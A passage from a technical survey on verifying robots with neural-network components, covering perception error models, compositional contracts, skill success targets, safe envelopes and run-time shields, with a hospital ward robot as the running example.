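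The tables show how a perception error can cause a steering error. Suppose the aeroplane is on the centre line but pointing right. TaxiNet reads the position correctly 84.2% of the time and misreads the heading as left 10.7% of the time. If both happen together, the rules turn the aeroplane further right, past the heading limit. The model treats the two readings as independent, so the probability of this combination is 0.842 × 0.107, or 9.0%. Other combinations raise the total chance of breaking the limit on the next step to 9.5%. For an aeroplane pointing left, the chance is only 0.6%.

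The model's size depends on how many answers the network can give, not on its number of layers or input pixels. PRISM checked 30 steps in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates took much more computation, and a separate tool that calculates confidence intervals could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

The team also modelled a guard that discards an image if activity inside the network matches patterns found in earlier errors. The guard kept 82.1% of the images, and the accuracy of the heading rose from 70% to 76%, which lowered the calculated chance of an accident. If the guard rejects ten images in a row, the system aborts. The calculated probability of this is about 3 in 100 million, but the model treats each image as an independent draw, and a dirty lens could cause all ten rejections.

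### Light that lasts

Later work on TaxiNet shows how much the independence assumption can matter. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The team built a separate error table for each and calculated the worst-case chance of an error over 40 steps, with at least a 90% chance that the aeroplane started on the line and pointing straight:

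| Lighting | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to a single table for all the images. That table makes the system look ten times as dangerous as it is in constant bright light, and a little over half as dangerous as it is in constant darkness. Real light doesn't change at random from one step to the next, so the 30.7% describes conditions no aeroplane would meet.

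Separate tables also make long checks faster. Watson and colleagues calculated the effect of each 20-step stretch once and could then combine the stretches in any order with little extra work. The initial calculations took about 80 seconds, while calculating 64 bright stretches directly took 482 seconds. If the order is unknown, they look for a limit e on the risk of any one stretch that still applies after each earlier stretch. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − e)^k. With a limit of 1% per stretch, the risk over 30 stretches is at most about 26%.

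### Choosing the rules from the error table

Engineers can also use an error table to design the logic layer. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* for a simulated robot that might collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller either continues or waits and checks again. In the model, another machine is nearby 80% of the time and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases, so a robot that never waits would collide on 20% of its trips. The controller must avoid collisions on at least 90% of trips, with the best possible trade-off between safety and speed.

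Their method, DeepDECS, also uses quick checks on each prediction. One check is whether the network's confidence is at least 80%. Another is whether a small change to the input could change the answer. The team measured the error rates separately for predictions that passed and failed. These are the results for the confidence check on 49,000 test cases:

| Confidence check | Collision courses recognised | Safe courses recognised |
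|---|---|---|
| Passed | 93% | 95% |
| Failed | 89% | 50% |

The controller can therefore treat the same prediction differently depending on the check. It has four probabilities of waiting, one for each combination of prediction and check result. Varying each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 11^4 = 14,641 possible controllers, and PRISM calculates the safety and journey time of each.

Either check gave a better trade-off than no check, and using both was best, though still worse than perfect perception. Controllers designed as if the network were always right performed differently from what the model predicted. In a second application, which alerts inattentive drivers, none of the controllers designed this way met the limits on both risk and nuisance.

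Designing the robot's controllers took less than an hour on a laptop, and designing the driver-alert controllers took five hours on five processors. The checks added 0.2 to 110 milliseconds to each prediction. Calinescu and colleagues also proved that if no controller with perfect perception can meet a requirement, no controller that relies on the network can either. Engineers can therefore rule out some designs before collecting any images.

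The guarantees depend on the test data representing the conditions in which the robot works. The team gives the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that has to work in snow.

### Learning a finite model

A neural network can learn which facts the simple model keeps, so that people don't have to choose them. It compresses each detailed state, or each image, into one of a limited number of codes, and a second network learns how likely each code is to follow another. Researchers call this a latent model. If each code consists of twelve yes/no values, for example, there are 4,096 possible codes, which a model checker can easily handle.

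Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action leads from them to matching states with the same probabilities. Merging bisimilar states loses nothing. Learned models rarely match the real system this exactly, so researchers measure the difference with a bisimulation distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and grows as two states differ more in their labels or future behaviour.

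A simpler bound shows how errors build up. Suppose that at every step, whatever the detailed state, the learned probabilities of the next code are off by at most e in total. If the model and the real system run side by side, the chance that they separate at any given step is at most e, so the chance that they have separated after T steps is at most T × e. Their probabilities of a violation therefore differ by at most T × e. For a five-minute delivery with 1,500 decisions, an error of 0.00001 per step gives a bound of 1.5 percentage points. An error of 0.001 gives a bound of 150 points, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100.

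Many bisimulation distances avoid this growth by giving less weight to later differences. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, a difference 500 steps ahead counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. The distance can therefore be small even when the simplified model misses a collision late in the delivery.

Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on the model's error for every state, but they usually estimate the error from sampled runs, which tends to give an average over the states the robot visited. If the robot rarely met a patient in the doorway during those runs, the average can be tiny even though the model is badly wrong about that case.

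| Model of the classifier | What engineers can conclude about the ward robot | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary output | It enters only after an "empty" reading | Proof for any network |
| Fixed error rates | The chance of a forbidden entry in 50 visits is 63.6% | Exact calculation from estimated rates |
| Ranges of error rates | The chance is between about 45% and 79% | Statistical confidence, if future visits resemble the tests |
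| Learned finite model | The chance is within T × e of the model's result | Proof if e holds for every state; otherwise statistical confidence |

Engineers can also replace the camera with a network that generates images, as in the taxiway problem in the neural network competition. Akinwande and colleagues trained one whose inputs are the car's state and physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can tell which conditions a proof covers. The verifier lets these conditions take any permitted value at every step. That includes sequences such as lasting darkness, so correlated errors don't undermine the proof as they do when the model uses probabilities. The proof still covers only images that the network can generate.

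### Whether a proof about a model says anything about the world

Critics of formal verification argue that a proof covers only the model, not the world the robot works in. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that such proofs usually assume the designers know where the relevant objects are, what every vehicle or person might do, and how each action changes positions and speeds.

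A small error in the equations of motion can invalidate a result. Suppose the ward robot travels at 1 metre per second and its model assumes it can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so that it stops within half a metre. On a wet floor, where it can brake only half as hard, it needs a full metre. A proof that the robot always stops in time, based on the half-metre distance, is still correct for the model, but the real robot can hit someone.

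For some robots, nobody can write down suitable equations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, a report on a 2024 seminar, Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues give the example of robots that handle objects through a lot of physical contact.

Fulton and colleagues accept the problem but don't think engineers should rely on statistics alone. They argue that proving a self-driving car safe by driving it would take an unrealistic amount of evidence, and that even a small change to the car would mean starting again.

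One reply to the critics is to write down every assumption so that people know what to check, though this doesn't make the assumptions true. If the proof assumes a certain braking strength, the hospital can test the brakes and keep the robot off wet floors. The robot can also check whether some assumptions hold while it works.

Fulton and colleagues suggest that when the robot detects a mismatch, it should learn a corrected model and derive new safety rules from it. They tried part of this in a video game. A program that learned the effects of its own actions produced much better restrictions than one that relied on assumptions made in advance. The experiments were exploratory, and the program found objects by matching them to stored pictures, with no guarantee that the matches were right.

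Engineers can also bound the mismatch by proving the requirement for a range of models. If the ward robot's proof covers any braking strength down to half the normal one, the proof still holds on the wet floor. However, the robot must then leave a full metre for stopping even when the floor is dry, which reduces its performance.

Ranges of error rates do the same for perception. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with a separate test of how well the model fits data from new conditions, and adjusts the guarantee accordingly. For example, a hospital that changes its uniforms could photograph rooms with staff in the new ones and compare the classifier's errors with the ranges in the proof. It would need enough new photographs, taken in the places and lighting where the robot makes its decisions.

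## Can the layers be checked separately and the results joined?

Checking components separately involves far fewer states than checking them together. Two components with 1,000 states each can form a joint model with a million states, while checking them one at a time covers only 2,000. Engineers can then combine the results into a statement about the whole robot, but only if each component's guarantee covers every situation the other components can create.

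### Contracts

A contract consists of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component meets whenever the assumption holds. For the ward robot's skill "drive through the isolation room door", the assumption could be that the robot starts within 20 centimetres of the doorway's centre line, and the guarantee could be that it enters the room without touching anything.

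Suppose one skill takes the robot from any state in a set A to some state in a set B, and another takes it from any state in C to some state in D. Running the first and then the second takes the robot from A to D if every state in B is also in C.

If "drive to the door" guarantees only that the robot stops within 30 centimetres of the centre line, the rule doesn't apply. Both skills can meet their contracts, but a robot that stops 25 centimetres off starts the next skill from a state that no proof or test covered, so it may or may not get through. Engineers can fix this by training the robot to stop more precisely, training the door skill from a wider range of starting positions, or adding a short skill that centres the robot.

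The two layers join in the same way. The planner's guarantee depends on the room being empty whenever the robot believes it is, but we can guarantee only a limit on how often the classifier is wrong. The joint guarantee is therefore statistical, even though the planner's part is proved.

Contracts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose the ward robot must leave a doorway once a cleaning machine has backed away, and the machine must back away once the robot has left. If neither ever moves, both contracts hold and the doorway stays blocked. Such circular contracts can still work for safety requirements. If each machine must keep its guarantee for one step longer than the other has kept its own, neither can be the first to break its guarantee.

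Hengst and colleagues point out that the usual software for connecting robot components, such as the Robot Operating System (ROS), gives engineers no basis for establishing properties of the whole robot. Contracts between components can provide that basis. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, the study of the nuclear-waste robot, writes a contract for each ROS component, made up of an assumption and a guarantee in first-order logic, and gives rules for combining the contracts.

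### Proving the decisions and testing the rest

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues model-check the robot's belief-desire-intention program with arbitrary inputs in place of the sensors, then test and monitor the rest of the robot.

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies this division of labour to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and every message takes minutes to arrive. The team added a program that makes the high-level decisions on board, then checked the different software components with a mixture of formal and informal methods. Together the results support a case for trusting the rover, but a proof about a program's beliefs and a set of simulated drives don't combine into one theorem.

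Testers can still use the proof to decide what to test. If the ward robot's planner assumes that "enter" always leaves the robot either in the isolation room or in the corridor, testers should try to make it stall in the doorway. Heintz and colleagues report that the verification group at the Dagstuhl seminar went further. The group suggested that engineers prove as much as possible from as few assumptions as possible, estimate the risk in each remaining assumption, and monitor those assumptions during operation. It also listed combining verified components into verified systems as an unsolved challenge.

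This approach works with a neural network of any size, but it doesn't give a probability that the whole mission will succeed.

### From a mission target to a target for each skill

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) start with the success probability required for the whole mission and work out what each learned skill must achieve. Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state, it must reach an exit state in time with probability p.

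The planner uses a small model in which a skill either succeeds with probability p or ends the mission in failure. The model can be this simple because the exit states of each skill must lie entirely inside the entry states of any other skill they overlap with. In one experiment, a ball must finish each skill within half a metre of a set point and moving at no more than half a metre per second.

If every skill meets its target from every entry state, the real mission provably succeeds at least as often as the small model predicts. The skills' successes don't need to be independent, because each target applies wherever the previous skill ended. However, the state must include anything that affects success, such as the lighting or the battery level.

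The team tested the method in a simulated labyrinth with twelve possible skills, where 10% of actions went wrong and touching lava ended the mission. The target for mission success was 95%. The program first chose the shortest route, which used four skills and passed the lava. Two of those skills needed a success rate of about 97%, and the other two had to be almost perfect. After 500,000 training steps, the skill for the upper lava room had reached only 88%, so the program recalculated the targets and switched to a longer route without lava. This route used five skills with targets of 99% each, which was just enough to meet the mission target, since 0.99^5 is 0.951. The program never trained the skills that neither route needed.

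The program made the same switch when the skills worked from camera images. The skill for the lava room then reached 94%, but the predicted success rate for the mission was 91%, four points too low.

The predictions closely matched the measured success rates, but each skill's rate came from only 300 test runs, too few for a firm guarantee. Even if all five skills had succeeded in every run, an engineer could claim with 95% confidence only that each succeeds at least 98.5% of the time, which gives a minimum of 92.6% for the mission. Neary and colleagues describe the estimates as rough.

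### How many trials a guarantee takes

Suppose the ward robot uses eight skills to make a delivery. If each succeeds at least 99% of the time from every permitted start, the delivery succeeds at least 0.99^8 = 92.3% of the time. To guarantee 95% for the delivery, each skill needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/8), or about 99.36%.

Engineers can test for this by running each skill many times and accepting it only if it never fails. A skill just short of the target would pass n trials with probability 0.95^(n/8). To be 95% confident in all eight skills at once, they can allow each a 0.05/8 = 0.625% chance of passing when it shouldn't. That takes 792 failure-free trials per skill, or 6,336 in all.

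Testing one fixed plan from end to end takes far fewer skill executions than checking the layers separately. A plan that succeeds less than 95% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 runs, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%. With eight skill executions per run, the test uses 59 × 8 = 472. Thirteen plans would need 6,136 executions and fourteen would need 6,608, so separate checking takes fewer executions from about the fourteenth plan. Separate checking also covers every other plan that uses up to eight of these skills in a permitted order.

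The comparison slightly favours end-to-end testing, because the end-to-end runs give 95% confidence in each plan but not in all of them together. For 95% confidence in eight plans at once, the hospital would need 99 runs of each, or 6,336 skill executions in total. With nine or more plans, separate checking needs fewer executions.

The skills are likely to pass only if they fail much less often than their targets allow. A skill that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 45% chance of completing 792 trials without a failure, and eight such skills have a 0.2% chance of all passing. Allowing each skill one failure raises the number of trials needed to 1,120 per skill.

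A weak skill also increases the number of trials the others need. If one of the eight can reach only 97%, the other seven need 99.7% each, and demonstrating that takes 1,706 failure-free trials per skill.

All these figures depend on where the test runs start. The trials measure a skill's average success rate over the starting states the testers chose, whereas the theorem requires each skill to meet its target from every entry state. Suppose the door skill fails one time in ten when the robot starts beside the door frame and never fails elsewhere. If 1% of the test runs start beside the frame, the skill's average success rate is 99.9%, well above its target. But if the previous skill always stops beside the frame, the door skill succeeds only 90% of the time, and the delivery misses its 95% target even if the other seven skills are perfect.

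Testers could start each run where the previous skill actually stopped, but those starting points change whenever engineers retrain the previous skill or the planner replaces it with another. An end-to-end test avoids this problem for the plan it covers, because each skill starts wherever the previous one leaves the robot.

### Synthesising a planner over learned policies

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) addresses the change in starting states. It assumes designers have a map of the rooms but can't model what happens inside them, as in a warehouse with forklifts and workers. In simulation, a neural network learns to leave a room by a given exit while avoiding obstacles. A synthesis algorithm then produces a planner that chooses an exit each time the robot enters a room.

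The networks are too large for synthesis, so the team trains each policy together with a small finite model of the room. They estimate the model's error from sampled steps and give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means the error is very likely to be no more than a stated margin above the estimate. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, this takes about 15,000 sampled steps.

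The planner's own model has one state for each direction of travel through each doorway, plus one for failure, however large the rooms are. The team proved that the best planner needs to remember nothing about the robot's route except which door it came in by. The door matters because heading for the same exit may be safe from one door but take the robot into an obstacle from another.

In training, the robot starts from positions the designers chose, but in use its starting positions depend on the previous policy and the planner. The team proved that the guarantees carry over if the training starts lead the robot through every state it can meet in use, although the error may grow by a constant factor. An earlier version of the paper, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), gives a formula for that factor. It is the largest ratio of a starting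 state's probability in use to its probability in training, raised to the power of the number of states. If that ratio is 2 and the room has 400 states, the factor is 2^400, a 121-digit number.

The measured errors also make the guarantee too loose to be useful. They range from 0.32 to 0.78 per step, and the formula that limits the average gap between predicted and true scores multiplies them by 99. The resulting limit is at least 31, but the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. The measured errors are this large partly because the estimate counts chance as error. If an obstacle moves left or right with equal probability and the model contains exactly those probabilities, the estimated error is still 0.5.

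The experiments are therefore a better guide to accuracy than the guarantee is. The team tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom, with moving adversaries as obstacles. In the scores, a success loses 1% of its value for every step taken, and each measured figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Environment | Adversaries | Missions that reached the goal | Predicted score | Measured score |
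|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions were good in Doom and far too high in the grid. The team reused the same policies as they added rooms and adversaries. This saved a lot of training, because nine rooms with four exits each needed only four policies (one per direction) instead of 36. But a reused policy can still perform badly in a new building.

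A planner can also amplify errors in its model, because it looks for routes with high predicted success and some of those predictions are too high. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but its training did not include the forklifts that use that route. He argues that engineers should treat the match between model and world as a contract that needs constant upkeep, and that the robot should mark such a route as uncertified.

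### Replacing trials with certificates

If engineers have a mathematical model of the robot's motion, they can prove a skill's success rate for every entry state instead of estimating it. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a certificate together with the policy for each subtask, then combines the policies into one that meets the whole specification with the required probability.

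The certificate is a probabilistic counterpart to the barrier and Lyapunov functions. It gives every state a nonnegative number that is at most 1 at every permitted start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. The number must fall on average at each step until the robot reaches its goal. A number that meets these conditions has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the robot reaches its goal safely at least 99% of the time.

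This removes the problem with starting states, because the proof covers all of them. But Delgrange and colleagues note that it requires the designers to know how the robot's actions change its state, whereas their own method needs only a simulator.

### Keeping a network inside a safe envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, split verification into a proof about physics and a check of the network. They take an envelope, which is a set of safe actions for each situation, and prove that any controller that stays inside it is safe. They then verify that the network always chooses an action from the envelope.

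The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that contain both instructions and equations of motion. In this logic, [program] P means that P is true after every possible run of the program. For a car following another car, the requirement has the form:

safe start → [(choose an action; move for up to T seconds)*] distance > 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", so the proof has no time limit.

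For the ward robot, suppose a parked trolley is d metres ahead. The robot approaches at speed v, can brake at rate B and makes a new decision every T seconds. It may choose an acceleration a if it could still stop in time afterwards:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) < d

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before its next decision, and the last is its braking distance from the new speed. At 1 metre per second, with B = 1 and a decision every 0.1 seconds, keeping a steady speed requires 0.6 metres. Accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared requires about 0.65 metres. With the trolley 0.62 metres away, the robot may therefore keep its speed or brake, but may not accelerate at that rate.

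The proof relies on an invariant, v²/(2B) < d, which means that the robot can still stop. Every permitted action preserves this invariant, so each step ends in a state where the next step's guarantee applies. This is the same rule used for joining skills, applied to single decisions.

The remaining step is to check that the network chooses a permitted acceleration for every speed and distance that satisfy this condition. As with a barrier certificate, the tool checks only one decision at a time. Teuber and colleagues derive the condition for the network automatically from the proof about the envelope.

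Conditions like this one contain squared terms, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. The team's algorithm, Mosaic, encloses these conditions in linear ones that an ordinary verifier can check, then checks any apparent violation against the original conditions. It returns either a proof or a full list of the regions where the network leaves the envelope, which engineers can use to retrain the network.

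The team applied the method to cruise control, steering and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For the collision-avoidance system, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and listed the violations in others. In the two-aircraft experiment that checked both layers jointly, the longest completed check covered five seconds.

The method needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Control engineers have worked out such envelopes for many cars and aircraft, but not for a robot folding laundry. The example above also assumes that the network receives the true distance and speed. For the ward robot, the method could show that a navigation skill always stops before an obstacle if it receives the correct distance, but it couldn't show that the classifier recognises a patient. A network that fails the check may still be safe, because an envelope can exclude some safe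 actions.

### Should engineers build robots in modules?

All of these methods need a robot with parts that engineers can describe separately. Some researchers conclude that engineers should build robots in modules to make verification possible. Neary and colleagues point out that engineers have long divided complex systems this way to develop and test each part independently. In their own experiments, they built four labyrinths from the same six rooms, and by the fourth they could reuse skills from the earlier ones. Before the robot had taken a step in the fourth labyrinth, they predicted that it would meet its 95% target there.

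The main objection is that dividing a robot into modules may make it worse at its job. Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that scale with data and computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. A list of skills with entry and exit states is knowledge of this kind. An interface between modules also discards information. The ward robot's classifier passes on only "occupied" or "empty", while a single network that controls the wheels directly from camera images could respond to a curtain starting to move.

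The bitter lesson generalises from the history of AI, though, and doesn't settle which design is better for a particular robot. The modular systems did better in the experiments here, but the comparisons are uneven. In the simple labyrinth, Neary and colleagues' modular system met its target in under 2 million training steps, while a single network took about 30 million. In a version with realistic physics, the modular system needed 450,000 steps, and the single network still failed after 13 million. The team calls the comparison unfair because the modular system was given the entry and exit states in advance. A single network also did poorly in Delgrange and colleagues' nine-room grid, but it had to learn the whole route, while their planner had a map.

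A modular design loses more performance on some tasks than on others. If the ward robot stops completely between skills, and brakes and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, each stop adds about one second. A delivery with eight skills has seven such stops, and the delay hardly matters in a hospital. Folding a bed sheet has no natural stopping points, because the cloth keeps moving and its shape is hard to describe. Heintz and colleagues report that the seminar's planning group expected it to be more than ten years before robots could plan such tasks.

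Engineers can also use end-to-end learning inside a module. Neary and colleagues' camera-based skills go straight from image to action, and the contract covers only where each skill starts and ends. Designers therefore have to decide how large to make the modules. If the ward robot's eight skills were combined into two longer ones, each would need a 97.5% success rate and 144 trials without a failure. Testing both would take the equivalent of 1,152 runs of the original skills instead of 6,336, but the hospital could reuse the results only for plans that include those longer journeys in full.

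## Can a run-time guard stand in for a proof?

A run-time guard can replace a proof about the learned layer when the requirement is safety. The guard checks each choice the network makes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones, so engineers don't have to show in advance that every possible choice is safe. The network can therefore be any size. Somebody still has to prove that the guard works, and that proof relies on a model of the surroundings and on accurate sensors. A guard that is too cautious can also stop the robot from doing its job.

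### Computing a shield

A shield is a guard computed automatically from a model and a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. As in synthesis, the tool that computes the shield treats the surroundings as an opponent that may do anything the model permits, and the robot wins if it never reaches an unsafe state.

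The tool starts with the set W of all states that satisfy the safety rule. It removes every state in which each available action could lead outside W. This may leave other states without a safe action, so it repeats the step until nothing more drops out. W then contains exactly the states from which the robot can stay safe forever. In each state s of W, the shield permits these actions:

allowed(s) = { a : every state that can follow s under a is in W }

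The work is polynomial in the number of states, so state explosion is again the main limit.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the tool has to look several steps ahead. The level must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and once the valve opens it must stay open for three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at once, but over those three seconds the level could reach 96, 98 and then 100 litres. The tool first removes the state with 98 litres and one second left to wait, then the state with 96 litres and two seconds left. The shield therefore blocks "open" whenever the level is above 93 litres.

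Alshiekh and colleagues proved that no network, trained or untrained, can break the rule while its shield is active. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if the surroundings could then cause a violation that the robot might be unable to prevent. Both results assume that the surroundings behave only in ways the model allows, so the guarantee no longer applies if 3 litres a second flow into the tank.

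The result covers safety only. A shield of this kind can't make the ward robot deliver its medicines, because that is a liveness requirement.

### Filters, fallback controllers and alarms

A shield filters a network's actions, either by giving the network a list of permitted actions to choose from or by replacing its choice if that choice is unsafe. Engineers can add the second version to a finished network without retraining it. The onboard layer that checks each path proposed by Waymo's driving model does a similar job.

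Control engineers have used another arrangement, called Simplex, since the 1990s. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the robot can leave the region from which the simple controller can keep it safe. For the ward robot, the simple controller could brake. A drone can't stop in mid-air by cutting its motors, so it needs a verified controller for hovering or landing. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller works from every state in the region and that the switch always acts in time. They usually also require a margin before switching back, so that the robot doesn't alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

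*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that looks ahead while the robot works and calls the fallback controller if it can't certify the proposed action. This avoids computing the whole safe region in advance but takes more computation at every step.

A monitor that only raises an alarm is simpler because it needs no safe region or fallback controller. It compares the robot's readings with the specification and alerts a person or another program. A proof about such a monitor shows that its alarms are correct for the readings it receives, but not that the robot is safe.

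Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* automatically derives two run-time checks from a proof in differential dynamic logic. The first is a filter that permits only actions the proof covers. The second is an alarm that compares the robot's actual motion with the equations in the proof. If the ward robot brakes for 0.2 seconds and slows by 0.1 metres per second instead of the expected 0.2, the alarm detects that the model is wrong, perhaps because the floor is wet.

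### Raising the alarm early

An alarm is more useful before a violation than after it. Suppose the ward robot predicts where a person will be in two seconds, and the hospital wants a warning if that person might come within half a metre of the robot. The prediction needs a margin of error, which conformal prediction calculates from past errors for any kind of network.

The engineers record 199 encounters that they did not use for training and measure the prediction error in each. They sort the errors and take the 190th smallest. A new encounter of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 200, so there is at least a 190/200 = 95% chance that its error is no larger than that value. If the value is 0.6 metres, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted distance is below 1.1 metres. For n recorded errors and an accepted failure probability δ, the margin is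 the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean "round up". A failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded encounters.

The method assumes that the new encounter and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if the recordings show mostly nurses and the robot now meets mostly visitors. It can also fail when the robot reacts to the alarm, because people may move differently around a robot that has slowed down. Errors within one encounter tend to be similar, so engineers usually use one number from each encounter, such as its largest error.

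The 95% is an average over all encounters. It could be 99% during the day and much lower at night, when fewer people are around.

### A braking guard for the ward robot

Suppose the ward robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and its brakes act 0.2 seconds after a decision. The guard can apply the safe-envelope condition, which for a robot keeping a steady speed reduces to

d ≥ v²/(2b) + tv

where d is the clear distance ahead, v the speed, b the braking rate and t the delay. Fulton and colleagues use the same kind of guard for a car approaching a stop sign. The check is one line of arithmetic, so it adds almost nothing to the delay.

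With an assumed braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the guard requires 1.125 + 0.3 = 1.43 metres. With half that rate, it requires 2.25 + 0.3 = 2.55 metres. If a trolley is parked 2 metres ahead, the guard lets the robot drive on under the first assumption and makes it brake under the second.

On a dry floor, the second robot brakes too early. On a wet floor, the first robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. It starts braking too late and hits the trolley at about 1.06 metres per second.

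Even the cautious guard works only if the trolley is visible in time. If somebody pushes it out of a side room 2 metres ahead on the wet floor, the robot brakes immediately but still hits it at about 0.74 metres per second, because the robot was already outside the safe region when the trolley appeared. To avoid this, the guard would have to limit the robot's speed near every side door, to about 1.3 metres per second if a trolley could appear 2 metres ahead.

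### What the guard has to be given

A guard can be no more accurate than its sensors. If the ward robot's guard relies on the same classifier as the planner, it will miss the same patients. A separate sensor, such as a heat detector in the room, would help if it fails in different situations from the classifier.

Experiments often avoid this problem. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a network played the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, a source of correct values that a hospital doesn't have.

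If the robot can't observe its full state, the shield must permit only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations so far, so it must track sets of states. Eight states can form 255 non-empty sets, and twenty can form more than a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by dividing the model into parts, computing their shields in parallel and sharing information between them. In its experiments, this was more efficient and preserved the shields' safety properties.

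A guard also needs a safe action to permit. Fulton and Platzer's results exclude every starting state from which even full braking would end in a crash. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) presents a method that learns a shield from data, but assumes that engineers already have a set of safe states to start from.

Rules that are reasonable on their own can together leave a robot with no safe action. If the ward robot must stay half a metre from people and leave a doorway within ten seconds, a person standing on each side of the doorway can make it impossible to obey both rules. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), presents a way to check for such conflicts before the robot starts work. They call a shield realisable if it can find a safe action in every state, and they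 proved that this can be checked even for rules that depend on the past, such as "don't drive in loops". Their shields handle continuous positions and movements. In a navigation task, the shield kept the robot safe without lowering its success rate.

### Safe robots that do little work

Early shields were quick to compute for small models. Alshiekh and colleagues computed them in 0.6 seconds for a robot sharing a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, and in 2 seconds for a 9-by-9 grid with bombs. In all their tests, including those with a simulated car and the game *Seaquest*, the shielded learners broke no safety rule and did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones.

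Fulton and Platzer's results are less encouraging about usefulness. They trained a simulated car to follow another one, then tested it from 12,848 starting states. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Outcome | With the guard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed properly | 473 | 72 |

The guard removed every crash, but the car still followed properly from only 3.7% of the starting states. From most of the states where it would have crashed, it now lost the car in front. The paper's text describes the guarded car as falling behind less often, but its figures show the opposite. The guard can't be the main reason for the poor performance, since the unguarded car followed properly even less often. The team used a very simple learning method, and a guard only removes bad actions; it doesn't find good ones.

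The guard also helped when the model was slightly wrong. The team gave the gap between the cars a 5% chance of suddenly shrinking, which the proof did not allow for. Across different amounts of training, the guarded car crashed from three to seven starting states, and the unguarded car crashed from more than 10,000.

A guard can also freeze a robot that would otherwise work well. Suppose a person is standing in a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and the ward robot needs two seconds to pass. In that time, someone walking at 1.2 metres per second could reach any point across the corridor. A guard that treats the person as an opponent will therefore keep the robot waiting until the person leaves.

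Engineers can assume that people don't deliberately step in front of the robot, but the proof then depends on that assumption. Engineers can also weaken the rule to allow the robot near a person as long as it can stop before any contact. The robot could then move slowly past the person, but the person could still walk into it.

### Why blocking actions can disrupt learning

If a guard is active during training, some actions come from the network's policy and the guard together, but the usual training method updates the network as if its own policy had produced them all, as Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. The network can then settle on a poor policy even if the guard always correctly identifies which actions are safe.

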